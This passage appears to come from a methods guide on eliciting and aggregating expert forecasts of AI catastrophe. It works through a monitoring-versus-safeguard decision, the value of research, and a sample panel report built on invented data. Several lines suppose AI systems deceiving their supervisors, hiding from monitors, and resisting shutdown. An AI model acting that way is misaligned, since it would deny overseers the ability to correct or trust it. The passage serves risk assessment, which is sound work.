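Monitoring is better than doing nothing in every column, so the official can rule out doing nothing without settling the dispute. But the choice between monitoring and the full safeguard depends on the dispute. An official who uses the arithmetic mean buys the full safeguard, and one who uses the geometric mean of odds buys monitoring.

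The better choice changes at a 19% probability of catastrophe, where 0.5 + 50p = 10. The official therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 19%, not find its exact value. This means she should buy the full safeguard if she gives the theory held by Ben's half more than about a 45% chance of being right.

She could also try to limit her worst possible mistake. If she chooses monitoring and Ben is right, she overpays by $10.5 billion. If she chooses the full safeguard and Ana is right, she overpays by $8.5 billion. The full safeguard has the smaller worst mistake, so an official who is unwilling to put a number on w has a reason to choose it. But this method lets the most extreme expert on the panel strongly influence the choice. A single forecast of 99% would raise the worst mistake from monitoring to $40 billion, however weak the reasons for that forecast.

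The table assumes that everyone agrees about how well the options work. Ben's half may believe that capable systems would hide from the monitors. They would then see monitoring as a waste of $0.5 billion, and it would no longer appeal to both sides. The organiser should therefore ask each subgroup how likely the catastrophe is under each option. An average can also obscure this kind of disagreement. In the 2026 Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations lowered the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. Every expert could have expected a moderate improvement, or half could have expected a large one and the rest none.

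#### What research on a crux is worth

The same table shows how much to spend to find out which theory is right. Suppose the official gives each theory a 50% chance. Without more information, she would buy the full safeguard for $10 billion. If researchers could tell her for certain which theory is right, she would choose monitoring in half the cases, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion, and the full safeguard in the other half. Her expected cost would fall to $5.75 billion, so she should pay up to $4.25 billion for the answer.

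Real studies can point to the wrong theory, so the table below shows the value of a study that points to the right one only some of the time.

| How often the study is right | Chance of catastrophe if it favours Ana | Chance if it favours Ben | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 40% | $4.25 billion |
| 80% | 9.6% | 32.4% | $2.35 billion |
| 55% | 19.1% | 22.9% | Nothing |

In the last row, the official would buy the full safeguard whatever the study found, because both results leave the chance above 19%. The study would still move the experts' forecasts a little. An organiser who ranks cruxes by how far they would move those forecasts should therefore also ask whether resolving each one would change a decision.

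These figures assume that the catastrophe doesn't happen during the study and that the full safeguard will still be available afterwards at the same price. If the study would take three years, the official can buy monitoring in the meantime, but she may later have to pay for the full safeguard as well.

### A model report on one scenario

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, also from the European Food Safety Authority, lists steps that every method of collecting expert judgements requires, including defining the question well, choosing experts with the right expertise, reviewing the evidence and recording the experts' reasons. To judge a panel's result, readers need to see how the organiser carried out these steps. The following example report covers one scenario, uses invented data from 20 experts and would fit on one page.

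| Item | What the organiser reports |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is the chance that, by 31 December 2031, AI systems that nobody can shut down cause more than 1 million deaths? Give the chance for the whole period and assume no new laws." |
| Raters | The organiser invited 60 experts. 24 answered and 20 finished. The four who left had answered 1%, 3%, 30% and 50%. |
| All forecasts | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 12%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 40%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% |
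| Subgroups | Lower group: ten experts, median 2%. Higher group: nine experts, median 40%. The expert who answered 12% fits neither. |
| How the analyst found them | By clustering first-round ratings of 12 other scenarios, after subtracting each expert's average. The groups also predicted the ratings of 12 further scenarios. |
| Experts' own uncertainty | Members of the lower group typically consider 0.2% to 10% reasonable, and members of the higher group 10% to 70%. |
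| What both groups accept | AI systems have deceived their supervisors in published tests. |
| Main assumption, lower group | Those tests say little about how systems behave in ordinary use. |
| Main assumption, higher group | Deception in tests carries over to use, and more capable systems hide it better. |
| Errors corrected | One expert had given a yearly chance of 0.1%, which is 0.5% over five years. Another had typed 4% instead of 40%. The data file contains both versions. |
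| With mandatory monitoring | Lower group: median 1%. Higher group: median 30%. |
| What could test the assumptions | Auditors find, by the end of 2028, that a system in commercial use hid its actions from its supervisors. |
| Lower group on that test | 10% chance that auditors find this. The forecast would rise to 8% if they do and fall to 1.3% if they don't. |
| Higher group on that test | 60% chance that auditors find this. The forecast would rise to 50% if they do and fall to 25% if they don't. |
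| Single figures | Arithmetic mean 20%, geometric mean of odds 9.4%, median 8.5% |

The last row gives three figures because *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends exploring how sensitive the results are to the choice of method. Here they are very sensitive, since one figure is above 10% and two are below it. The same guidance recommends recording each expert's own uncertainty, and warns that experts may report how much outcomes vary from case to case instead of how unsure they are. An organiser can guard against this by asking each expert for the range of forecasts they would consider reasonable.

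The main assumptions take the most work to write. The organiser should show each subgroup its entry before publication and ask whether it is accurate, because a summary by someone who finds the other side more convincing can easily leave out the subgroup's best argument.

Many readers will see only a headline, so the organiser should write one that shows the panel is split, such as "Ten of 20 experts put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% or less, and nine put it at 25% or more." The headline "Experts see a 20% chance of AI catastrophe" would not describe the view of any of them.
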